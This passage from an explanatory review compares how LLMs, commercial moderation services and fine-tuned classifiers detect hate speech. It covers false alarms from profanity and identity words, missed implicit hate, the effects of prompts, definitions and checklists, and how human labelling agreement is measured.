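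1. They masked the profane word. Accuracy on harmless posts rose sharply, often to nearly 100%, so the profanity had caused most of the false alarms. Accuracy on hateful posts fell for every model, and most of all for Perspective.
2. They replaced the profane word with a tag showing only that a profanity had been there. Accuracy on hateful posts fell much less than with masking. The models evidently react to the presence of profanity more than to any particular word.
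3. They added a general swear word to the end of posts that had none. This turned many harmless posts into false alarms, especially for the larger models. It made little difference to the LLMs' accuracy on hateful posts.

Masking profanity is an imperfect test on hateful posts because it can also remove the hate. If the masked word is a slur, the post may no longer have a target, and a person might call it harmless too. Adding a swear word to a harmless post is a cleaner test, since "The train is late. Damn." is no more hateful than "The train is late." However, many of HateCheck's harmless posts are designed to closely resemble hateful ones, so a swear word may change the model's label more easily than it would for ordinary posts.

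Ye and colleagues also tested models on the unaltered posts in REACT, a multilingual collection of posts about marginalised groups. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy and how often two human annotators agreed.

| | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, profane | Harmless, no profanity | Harmless, profane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agreement | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
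| Qwen3 8B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Profanity lowered the LLMs' accuracy on harmless posts by 6 to 20 points, but people also agreed less about these posts, so some labels may be doubtful. The LLMs had more trouble with hate that contained no profanity, catching between 57% and 77% of it, although people rarely disagreed about it.

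The two larger LLMs caught more of this hate than the two smaller ones but also flagged more harmless profanity. They could be flagging posts more readily rather than understanding them better.

Llama Guard 3 was the most robust to profanity on the HateCheck posts that Ye and colleagues altered, but on REACT it tied for last place on harmless profanity. They still conclude that it is the most robust to profanity, and suggest its safety training as the reason.

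Asking the models to reason before answering often made the smaller ones more sensitive to profanity. The prompt told them to check for profanity before deciding whether the text was hateful, which may have encouraged the mistake the study was measuring.

### Hate without profanity missed

Trained classifiers have even more trouble with politely worded hate. Perspective caught only 13% of it in REACT. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in five commercial moderation services tested in 2024. OpenAI's service missed 9% of the hateful posts in HateXplain, where most hate is explicit, but 53% in the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of stereotypes and implicit hate. The opposite mistake was more common in HateXplain, where the service flagged 41% of the harmless posts, compared with 9% in SBIC.

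Hartmann and colleagues then read about a thousand of the posts that the services had missed. Between 19% and 28% of the codes they assigned, depending on the service, were for implicit hate. Another 8% to 15% were for posts that named the target group in an unusual way. But they judged that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses weren't hateful, so some of the services' apparent mistakes were mistakes in the data sets.

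In *Implicit Hate Target Span Identification in Zero- and Few-Shot Settings*, Boudraa, Favre and Urena (2025) studied whether model size and instruction tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow written requests) help with implicit hate. They used only models with up to 1 billion parameters and asked each to mark the words that identify the target of the hate, which is harder than deciding whether a post is hateful.

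RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million parameters, reached an F1 of 72.5 on the *Latent Hatred* corpus and 75.8 on SBIC. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion, reached 70.8 and 74.2. Boudraa and colleagues take this as evidence that size matters less than design and training, but they had fine-tuned the encoders on labeled examples and tested the LLMs without any. Size had no consistent effect within the SmolLM2 family of LLMs, where the 360-million-parameter version beat the 135-million version by about two points in one set of results and lost by about one in another.

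Instruction tuning raised F1 by 1.3 to 2.3 points for all four LLMs tested with and without it. This gain is also uncertain, because the smaller SmolLM2 has the same scores in the zero-shot results as after full fine-tuning, 66.0 and 69.8, which suggests a mix-up. The "correct" target words also came from an OpenAI model, so a high score partly measures agreement with another LLM.

The models often missed "Women are too emotional for politics", a plain stereotype with no rude words. They also often flagged "Non-binary is a concept for progressive people", an opinion about a concept.

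### Quotation and counter-speech flagged

Counter-speech, which challenges hate, often repeats the hateful words. The BERT classifiers tested with HateCheck usually flagged such posts as hateful. Newer systems still confuse using a hateful phrase with mentioning it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) warns that this error can silence people who object to hate. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9% of the codes given to each service's false alarms.

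*Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) tested whether several LLMs could distinguish sexist, anti-sexist and other posts about politics, and most did poorly. Mistral often overused both the sexist and anti-sexist labels, particularly around major political events.

A trained classifier can learn not to flag counter-speech, but it may then miss hate. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested simple classifiers on 144 items that mix Hindi and English. Half used a misogynist slur as an insult and half condemned its use. The researchers masked the slurs, so the classifiers had to rely on other words, such as the Hindi for "don't say". The best classifier flagged none of the 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 insults. The examples were constructed and expressed disapproval in a few recognisable phrases, while real counter-speech is more varied.

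Exempting every post that quotes hate would miss some hate speech, because people can use quotation to disguise their own hostility. Someone who writes "I'm only repeating what everyone says about Ruritanians" is technically quoting others, but may well agree with them.

### The word "you" taken for toxicity

Some harmless words, such as "you", also cause false alarms. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared toxicity labels from LLMs and crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. Toxicity is broader than hate and includes rudeness to an individual. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or a similar word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

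Part of this is general over-flagging, since Haiku called 22% of all comments toxic and the crowd only 7.6%. But Yue and Vance also tested seven LLMs on a 5% sample, limiting each to the crowd's flagging rate. All seven still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. Haiku made the same mistake on Reddit and on the social network Gab, where the study used hate speech labels.

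This mistake can create a false trend. People address each other more often deep in a thread, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply. The crowd's labels show it falling by 0.12 points. Showing Haiku the previous comment increased its error.

### Political talk and identity words flagged

Political posts, like hate speech, often express anger and name groups. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) found that Gemma 3 4B leaned strongly towards calling political tweets offensive. It did so in all three languages tested and under all four political personas, including one meant to play down offensiveness. In 89% of cases, the model put the probability that the tweet was offensive at either 0.95 or higher or 0.05 or lower. With so few scores in between, changing the threshold would correct few of its mistakes.

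The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited often reacted to identity words alone. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half hateful and half harmless, Google's service flagged 385, so at least 185 of the flagged texts were harmless. The researchers also compared sentences that differed only in the group they named. Replacing a majority identity with "gay" raised the services' hate scores by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

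Classifiers probably learn to associate neutral words for minorities with hate from their training data. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the HateXplain sentences with neutral words for the minorities they studied had a hate label. A classifier trained on such posts can reduce its loss by treating "gay" or "Muslim" as a sign of hate. Prompted LLMs may have learned similar associations from the web.

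Some apparent errors on political posts come from differing definitions of hate. HateDay's definition includes attacks on political groups, while HateCheck's does not. Neither definition includes genuine criticism of a policy or a politician.

### Dialect and reclaimed words

*Who Speaks Matters* (2024) tested whether four LLMs label a post differently if it contains clues to the author's ethnicity, either stated explicitly or suggested by dialect. Both kinds of clue changed some labels, and the number of changes varied with the ethnicity and the size of the model. These are older models, but the result shows that an LLM can react to who seems to be speaking as well as to what the post says.

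Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify because the speaker's identity matters. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general LLMs (including GPT-4o), four moderation models and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. None agreed reliably with the community, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Training a model specifically for moderation made little consistent difference.

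The models had a harder task than the annotators, who were told to assume that the post's author belonged to the group. A basic prompt with only the task and the post doesn't include that information, and a moderation system often lacks it too. Chance and Chang also had to convert some outputs. They counted any post that Llama Guard 3 labeled unsafe as derogatory, even though it might have flagged the post for sexual content or violence. Some of the errors may therefore be unrelated to the slur.

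Hartmann and colleagues found that reclaimed words made up 10% of the codes for false alarms at OpenAI's service, 4% to 6% at Amazon's and Microsoft's, and none at Google's or Perspective. Because these percentages are shares of each service's own mistakes, they don't show that the last two handle reclaimed words better. Google's service made so many mistakes with ordinary descriptions that other kinds make up a smaller share.

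### Opposite mistakes behind similar scores

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, measured two error rates for three open LLMs with 7 billion parameters each, using 500 tweets, 43% of which were hateful. The "false alarm rate" is the share of harmless tweets that a model labels as hateful. The "false benign rate" is the share of hateful tweets that it labels as harmless, which equals 1 minus recall. The false alarm rate is different from 1 minus precision, which is the share of tweets labeled hateful that are actually harmless.

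Mistral flagged 60% of the harmless tweets and missed 5% of the hateful ones. Zephyr flagged 24% and missed 32%. The table shows these rates as approximate numbers of tweets and adds results for Qwen2.5.

| | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets caught, of 215 | 147 | 204 | 201 |
| Hateful tweets missed | 68 | 11 | 14 |
| Harmless tweets flagged, of 285 | 68 | 172 | 152 |
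| F1 on the hate class | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Share of tweets labelled hateful | 43% | 75% | 71% |

Zephyr and Mistral have almost the same F1 on hate. F1 is 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms), so a miss and a false alarm have the same weight. Mistral has 104 more false alarms than Zephyr but catches 57 more hateful tweets, and the two differences nearly cancel. Macro-F1 shows a gap on this task because it also includes the harmless class. Averaged over all six of Kotte's tasks, which include irony and emotion, macro-F1 is close for the two models, at 0.66 for Zephyr and 0.68 for Mistral.

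If a platform deleted every flagged tweet, it would remove 172 harmless ones with Mistral and 68 with Zephyr. If moderators checked the flags first, Mistral would flag 376 tweets for them to read and miss 11 hateful ones, while Zephyr would flag 215 and miss 68. Mistral might suit a platform with plenty of moderators and vulnerable users. Zephyr would be less harmful where deletion is automatic, though still not good.

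Zephyr's estimate of the share of hateful tweets could also mislead a researcher. It is exactly right only because the model's 68 misses and 68 false alarms cancel out. With the same error rates, Zephyr would label about 28% of tweets as hateful in a sample where only 10% were.

Kotte describes these results as social-desirability bias, the tendency to prefer socially acceptable answers. A model might avoid a harsh label such as "offensive", or apply it too freely to avoid seeming permissive. Zephyr fits the first pattern on offensive language, missing 73% of the offensive tweets and flagging only 3% of the others. On abortion, all three models undercounted opposition and chose the neutral label too often. But this explanation is hard to test because it covers both too many flags and too few.

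A difference in definitions may be a simpler explanation for many of Mistral's false alarms. The tweets come from HatEval, which covers only hate against women and immigrants. Kotte's prompt asked only for "hate speech" or "non-hate", so if the model flagged an attack on another group, that would count as an error even though the attack was hate speech by most definitions.

### Disagreement between commercial models

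Well-known commercial systems also disagree about identical text. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) created more than 1.3 million sentences from templates, varying the insult and which of 125 groups it targeted. Seven systems gave each sentence a hate score between 0 and 1: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large, Perspective, and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral.

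Across all the hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences attacking "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. The systems' scores were closer for severe slurs, but their standard deviation was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

These scores are not on a common scale, so you can't tell from them exactly how often the systems would make different decisions. OpenAI's service flags text that scores above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags text above about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a text that scored 0.5. The LLMs had no fixed threshold, and the score at which they began to label text hate speech depended on the group. Claude and GPT-4o labelled nearly every hateful sentence that contained certain slurs as hate speech, whatever score they gave it.

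Some differences between groups may reflect a reasonable policy. The systems gave higher average scores to attacks on sexual orientation (0.82) and race (0.79) than to attacks on education level (0.56), and most definitions of hate speech cover the first two but not the third. Bias is a better explanation when scores differ between two groups that the policy is meant to protect equally.

The systems' scores differed most on praise. For sentences that paired a slur against Black people with a compliment, Claude gave scores of 0.86 to 1.00 and OpenAI's service gave 0.02 to 0.14. Claude treats the slur as hateful in any context, while OpenAI's service gives more weight to the friendly tone. Mistral's service scored praise for white nationalists above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored it at 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes count Mistral's result as a false positive, though many moderators would want to see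 such a post.

### Is safety training the cause?

Training chat models not to produce harmful text may also make them too likely to label other people's posts as harmful. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) investigated this idea with LLaMA-2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, and reported that they were excessively sensitive when detecting implicit hate. This doesn't prove that safety training was the cause. A proper test would compare false alarms and misses across copies of one model that differ only in their safety training. None of the studies described here did this.

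*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared heavily safety-trained models with "uncensored" ones, which have minimal safety training. The safety-trained models were 69.0% accurate and the uncensored ones 64.1%. Selvaganapathy and Nasim compared the models as deployed, so they don't attribute the difference to safety training alone. The overall accuracy figures don't show whether either kind flags too much text. Both kinds misunderstood irony and were less accurate for some target groups than for others.

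Kotte's audit has the same limitation, since its three models differ in both their original and later training. Two of its results are still evidence against a simple link between safety training and over-flagging. Zephyr was trained heavily on human-like preferences between answers, yet it flagged the fewest harmless tweets. All three models also labelled fewer tweets as hateful when the prompt described the model as committed to safety and avoiding harm, with Mistral's share falling from 75% to 70%.

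Classifiers without chat-style safety training also react to identity words and quoted slurs, so safety training can't be the only cause of these mistakes. It could still strengthen associations that a model has learned from ordinary text, but nobody has measured that effect separately.

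## How far do better prompts and written policies close the gap?

Some of LLMs' mistakes seem to come from the prompt. Kotte's prompt, for example, did not mention that HatEval covers only hate against women and immigrants. But adding a definition of hate speech usually changes macro-F1 by only a few points, and it often lowers the score. Splitting the decision into ten simpler questions helps more. On three hate data sets, this improved one open LLM by between half and nine tenths as much as fine-tuning did, though the comparison probably overstates the benefit of the questions. Small models trained to apply any written policy are promising, but their makers have published little about their accuracy on hate speech.

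### Adding a definition

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions from research, platform rules, official documents and chatbots, and identified 14 recurring elements. Their basic definition has four: some form of content, a target, malevolent intent, and a motive based on characteristics attributed to the target's group. Without that motive, the definition describes offensive language.

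They then added elements to the definition in two steps. First, they gave more detail about the form of communication, the target or the kinds of attack. Then they took the best resulting definition and added a list of characteristics such as race and religion, the possible consequences of hate speech, a statement that hate can be implicit, or an exception for attacks on someone's personality or opinions.

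They tested the definitions zero-shot on three small open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL. The test posts came from HateCheck, MHS and Learning from the Worst (LFTW), a collection of deliberately difficult posts. The table gives macro-F1 with no definition, with the definition used by the data set's creators, and with the best of the 18 definitions tested.

| Data set | Model | No definition | Data set's own | Best of 18 |
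|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama 3 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| HateCheck | Mistral | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| LFTW | Llama 3 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| LFTW | Mistral | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| LFTW | Flan-T5 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| MHS | Llama 3 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| MHS | Mistral | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| MHS | Flan-T5 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

The data set's own definition lowered the score in five of the nine cases, and by an average of 1.1 points over all nine, although it should be the most useful because it is the closest to what the annotators were asked to find. The best of 18 definitions raised the score by 1.5 points on average, but this overstates the benefit because the best was picked using the test posts. Llama's high score on HateCheck without a definition may also be inflated, since Melis and colleagues suspect that it had seen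 HateCheck in training.

No element of the definition helped all three models. Adding the statement about implicit hate to a definition that already listed group characteristics raised Mistral's score by 0.3 to 4.9 points and lowered Llama's by 1.3 to 2.3 points across all data sets. It barely affected Flan-T5's. A likely reason is that Mistral tended to miss hate in these tests while Llama tended to flag harmless posts. The statement tends to make a model flag more posts, which helps only if it was flagging too few. On Kotte's HatEval tweets, a Mistral model of the same size flagged far too many, so the same statement might have made its results worse.

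The exception for personal attacks had the opposite effect. On HateCheck, it cut Mistral's error rate from 35% to 23% on harmless posts that look hateful, but raised the error rate from 21% to 29% on hateful posts with disguised spelling. Both elements seem to work largely by changing how readily the model flags posts.

The wording of a definition matters about as much as its content. Llama scored 3.5 points higher with MHS's own definition than with the basic one that Melis and colleagues wrote, although both contain the same elements.

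### Do models follow the definition they are given?

One reason definitions help so little may be that models rely on the meanings they already associate with labels. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shuffling the definitions in three political codebooks, so that a label such as "rally" came with another category's definition. A model that followed the instructions would use each label in its new sense. The table shows how often Mistral 7B did this, averaged over ten shuffles.

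| Texts | Labels | Followed new definition | Kept original meaning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 12.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 2.0% |

Mistral chose the label with the matching definition about as often as random guessing would. After fine-tuning on the original labels, Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B both kept the original meanings 5 to 29 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning reliably increased their use of the new definitions in only one of six cases, by 2 points. So a fine-tuned LLM can become more accurate without getting better at following a written policy.

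This test is harsh because few real codebooks contradict the ordinary meaning of their labels. Mishra and colleagues point out that it measures whether a model accepts swapped definitions, not whether it can apply a slightly different boundary. None of the texts were about hate speech, but that phrase is familiar too, and a model may keep applying its usual meaning when a policy adds political groups or excludes insults to individuals.

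Short notes about specific cases can help stronger models. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of US congressional bills into topics. The models often put abortion bills under health, but the codebook puts them under civil rights. A model can't infer this convention on its own, but a prompt can state it in one sentence. HatEval B's rule that only an individual counts as a target is the same kind of convention.

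Gunes and colleagues tried every combination of label descriptions, short notes and worked examples on this task and on detecting emotion in survey answers. The first addition usually brought most of the improvement, while later ones added little and sometimes lowered the score. Putting several texts in one prompt, which saves money, often gave better results than sending them one at a time.

### Adding worked examples

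Few-shot prompting has a mixed record. It helped on all eight tasks that Pecher and colleagues tested, none of which involved hate speech, but it didn't help when Edman and colleagues tried it on abusive language.

Results depend heavily on the choice of examples. Mishra and colleagues compared random examples with labelled texts similar to the one being classified. Random examples lowered the weighted F1 score in all 12 comparisons, while similar ones usually raised it, as shown below.

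| Model | Prompt | Manifestos | US protests | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Labels only | 0.394 | 0.665 | 0.449 |
| Mistral 7B | With definitions | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Mistral 7B | With definitions and similar examples | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Labels only | 0.443 | 0.664 | 0.591 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | With definitions | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | With definitions and similar examples | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |

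The larger model did even better on two of the three tasks when given the similar examples without the definitions, scoring 0.610 on manifestos and 0.685 on protests.

Much of this gain doesn't depend on the LLM's understanding of the text. On the two tasks where examples helped most, giving each text the most common label among its nearest neighbours achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. When Mishra and colleagues changed the labels on the examples, the model's answers changed accordingly.

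Retrieving similar examples is closer to training a classifier than to zero-shot prompting, because it requires labelled posts and can pass on the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. On HatEval, the retrieved examples would probably also contain the misleading hashtags that hurt trained classifiers. The main practical advantage of retrieval is that an operator can correct or replace the examples without retraining the model.

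### Asking ten questions instead of one

The checklist method of Girón and colleagues never asks the LLM whether a post is hate speech. It works as follows.

1. The LLM gets the post and one yes-or-no question, with a short explanation and a few worked examples. It writes a brief justification and then answers.
2. The program repeats this for all ten questions in separate calls, so that one answer can't influence another. If the model refuses or gives an unclear answer, the program compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and takes the higher.
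3. The ten answers become a row of ones and zeros, with 1,024 possible combinations.
4. A decision tree, trained on labelled posts, turns the row into a probability of hate. It checks one answer at a time and follows a different branch for yes and no.

The questions ask whether the post:

1. targets a protected group or a member of one;
2. is hostile towards the target;
3. uses a slur;
4. dehumanises or vilifies the group;
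5. blames the group for wider problems;
6. calls for discrimination or exclusion;
7. threatens or wishes harm;
8. encourages or endorses violence;
9. expresses the author's own view, as opposed to a quotation or satire;
10. would make a reasonable member of the group feel attacked.

A careful reader might answer yes to questions 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10 for "Funny how the bicycles started vanishing the week the Ruritanians moved in", which would give the row 1100100011. A news report quoting the sentence would get a 0 for question 9, so the tree could classify it differently.

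The next table gives ROC AUC for one of the larger models tested, Mistral Small 24B, and for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The Stormfront dataset contains posts from a white supremacist forum.

| Method | MHS | HateXplain | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, zero-shot | 0.686 | 0.625 | 0.815 |
| Mistral, checklist, tree trained on other data sets | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.921 |
| Mistral, checklist, tree trained on this data set | 0.842 | 0.830 | 0.934 |
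| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on this data set | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.890 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned on this data set | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.934 |

Even without labels from the data set being tested, the checklist gave Mistral 49% of the improvement from fine-tuning on MHS, 59% on HateXplain and 89% on Stormfront. Mistral still trailed RoBERTa on MHS and HateXplain. The checklist helped all eight LLMs tested on every data set, except the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, on two data sets and a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on Stormfront.

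The zero-shot scores are probably too low to be a fair baseline, because they use the probability of "yes" after the model has written a justification. By then the answer is usually settled and the probability is close to 0 or 1, so the scores rank posts poorly even if the yes-or-no answers are good. The tree gives more finely graded scores, which raises ROC AUC without the model interpreting the posts any better. The checklist prompts also included worked examples, and the tree had learned from human labels, though only from other data sets.

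The comparison with fine-tuning is more reliable. This table shows the average ROC AUC on the four data sets not used for training.

| Trained on | Mistral 24B, checklist | Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | Gemma 3 27B, checklist | Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHS | 0.897 | 0.910 | 0.870 | 0.889 | 0.738 |
| HateXplain | 0.901 | 0.658 | 0.883 | 0.864 | 0.709 |
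| Stormfront | 0.863 | 0.809 | 0.846 | 0.862 | 0.751 |

On unseen data sets, every LLM with at least 3 billion parameters beat all the fine-tuned encoders when given the checklist. The checklist beat fine-tuned versions of the same LLMs in only 8 of 24 comparisons, and in none where the training set was MHS, the largest and most varied of the three training sets. Its biggest win, 0.901 against 0.658, probably reflects a failed training run, since most of the other LLMs fine-tuned on HateXplain scored between 0.83 and 0.88. DeBERTa's published score of 0.149 on HateXplain is far worse than guessing and must also be an error.

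The trees relied most on the questions about dehumanisation, threats, slurs and whether the author endorsed the message. They rarely used the first question, about a protected target, even though it is central to most definitions of hate speech. Girón and colleagues suggest that later questions make it redundant, because a post that dehumanises a group must have a target.

An operator can see which answers led to each decision, but the answers can be wrong. In one published example, the LLM counted "lunatics" as a slur. The tree also gave probabilities of only 0.51 to 0.60 for the labels it picked on the five posts that Girón and colleagues chose to illustrate its decisions.

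Making ten calls per post is slow. On one graphics processor, Mistral took 1.2 seconds to answer all the questions about a post, so a million posts would take about two weeks. Adapting the system to new labels takes little computation, though, because only the small tree needs retraining.

### Reasoning before answering

There is little evidence that step-by-step reasoning makes LLMs better at detecting hate. In the most direct test, by Ye and colleagues, it often made smaller models more sensitive to profanity. The checklist results don't show whether it helps, because the zero-shot models apparently also wrote a justification before answering.

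NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a small moderation model that can run with or without reasoning. The company recommends the faster mode, without reasoning, for standard safety categories and says that reasoning improves performance on complex or unfamiliar policies. If that holds for hate speech, reasoning would help most with policies that define hate speech differently from its ordinary meaning.

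LLMs can miss violations when a policy contains many rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, by Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, tested whether LLMs could tell when chatbot replies broke certain rules. The models often found a violation when they checked one rule alone, but none when the same rule was part of a longer list. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, decided that a reply about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke a rule on regulated advice, then found no violation when it had the whole rulebook. The problem grew with the number of rules in every model tested. Further training and clearer rules reduced it, but prompts for structured reasoning did not reliably do so.

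The test didn't involve hate speech, but a moderation policy is also a list of rules. Pasting all of a platform's rules into one prompt could make a model miss hate that it would catch with the hate speech rule alone.

### Models trained to read policies

Some developers now train small models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, to apply whatever policy they are given. Such a model takes the policy as part of its input, like a prompted LLM and unlike a classifier with fixed labels.

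*CoPE* (2025) describes an early example with 9 billion parameters, which takes less than 200 milliseconds per post on a data-centre processor. The paper reports high accuracy in several areas, including hate speech. The developer, Zentropi, uses what it calls a contradictory policy method. The name suggests that the model is trained on similar content under policies that require opposite answers, so it can't succeed by memorising one meaning for each label. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards such memorising because it uses only one codebook.

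Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (October 2026) introduced a newer version of the model that can check a post against several policies at once. The program reads the answers directly from the model's probabilities, so the model generates no text. The server also processes a long policy once and reuses the result for later posts. These changes make the model faster, and the probabilities give the operator adjustable scores, which a plain yes-or-no prompt does not.

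On Zentropi's own test of how well models follow policies, CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766, compared with 0.634 for its predecessor. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how accurately the model detects hate. Zentropi also acknowledges that when a model answers several questions together, one answer can affect another. It says it trained CoPE-B-S1 to avoid this, but still suggests checking uncertain cases one policy at a time before taking serious action.

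The company Musubi released a still smaller model, PolicyLM-1.7B, in the same month. It reads a platform's policy, scores every category from 0 to 1 in one pass, and is fast enough for live chat, according to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026), which gives no accuracy figures.

An earlier version, PolicyLM-1B, applies a custom policy as a whole and does not reliably respond to changes in a single clause, according to a copy of its published description hosted by Baseten, an AI infrastructure company. Many changes to a hate speech policy affect only one clause, such as adding age to the list of protected characteristics. The model is also weaker outside English, and its scores there are less well calibrated. PolicyLM-1.7B may have improved on both points.

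### The gains compared with training on labels

The next table lists the measured gains. F1 and ROC AUC are different scales, so only rows with the same measure and similar texts are directly comparable.

| Change | Texts | Effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the data set's own definition | Hate speech, three data sets | −8.1 to +3.8, macro-F1 |
| Adding the best of 18 definitions | Hate speech, three data sets | −4.7 to +6.1, macro-F1 |
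| Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on one data set | Hate and abuse, 15 tasks | +16 on average, macro-F1 |
| Adding codebook definitions | Political, three data sets | −1.2 to +11.3, weighted F1 |
| Adding similar labelled examples as well | Political, three data sets | −1.3 to +22.6, weighted F1 |
| Checklist with no labels from the data set | Hate speech, three data sets | +11 to +18, ROC AUC |
| Fine-tuning the same model on the data set | Hate speech, three data sets | +12 to +30, ROC AUC |

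These tests used fairly small models, and a stronger LLM may follow definitions more closely. But in October 2026, Jev still scored 19 points below a fine-tuned DeBERTa on HateXplain when given one-sentence label descriptions.

The gap can disappear when a policy is more concrete. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Gibson and Elmalaha, compared classifiers for Airbnb's rules on pricing and payment transparency. Their small fine-tuned model did about as well as the best prompted LLMs, but it answered in under 100 milliseconds at about 1% of the cost. A rule against hidden fees is probably easier to specify than a rule against jokes that demean a group.

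Finding a better prompt can also require labels, because candidate prompts have to be tested. With 200 labelled posts and an accuracy of around 80%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 5.5 points, which is larger than the difference between most of the definitions that Melis and colleagues tested. Comparing two prompts on the same posts narrows the margin, but a reliable choice could still require several hundred labels. On HateXplain, DeBERTa needed only 100 to 250 training labels to overtake Jev, plus a separate set for choosing its settings.

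## Are the human labels good enough to name a winner?

Human labels can show which detector better reproduces one group's decisions, but they often can't show which one recognises hate better. People disagree about many posts, so a test set records the opinions of the group that labelled it, or that group's reading of a rulebook. A classifier trained on the same group's labels has an advantage over an LLM that has never seen those labels. That advantage matters only if the user wants that group's decisions.

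### Learning hate or learning habits

A common objection to the fine-tuned classifiers' lead is that they have learned a team's labelling habits and don't recognise hate any better. HIPPO's results support this, since about 70% of its gain over the untrained model depended on labels from the data set under test. But learning such habits is part of the job when a classifier moderates a platform, because the platform's rules are habits of the same kind. A general understanding of hatred isn't enough to work out whether a platform protects people from attacks on their age or their politics, but a classifier can learn this from thousands of past decisions.

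The reply doesn't help a researcher who uses another team's data set, and even a platform wants its classifier to copy only some of its moderators' habits. If the moderators wrongly flag posts in a certain dialect, the classifier will learn to do the same, and a test labelled by the same moderators will count those errors as correct.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine LLMs to explain in their own words what makes a text toxic, and measured how closely each explanation resembled the definitions behind six data sets. Within a data set, models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately (a partial correlation of 0.41). The correlation is moderate and doesn't prove cause, but it suggests that an LLM can do well zero-shot partly because its definition of toxicity happens to match the annotators'.

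That idea is hard to change. Definitions, worked examples and automatically improved prompts corrected only 35% of the models' zero-shot errors. The models did flag more posts with a broad definition and fewer with a narrow one, but their stated confidence stayed at about 85% to 91% even when the definition came from the wrong data set. So an operator can't use stated confidence to tell whether the policy in the prompt differs from the one used to label the data.

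### How much two annotators agree

Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each flag 100 of 1,000 posts as hateful, and their flags overlap on 55 posts.

| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| A doesn't flag | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The calculation has three steps.

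1. The annotators agree on 55 + 855 = 910 posts, or 91%.
2. If each had picked 100 posts at random, they would both have flagged about 10 and both passed about 810, so chance alone would give 82% agreement.
3. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible: (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.50.

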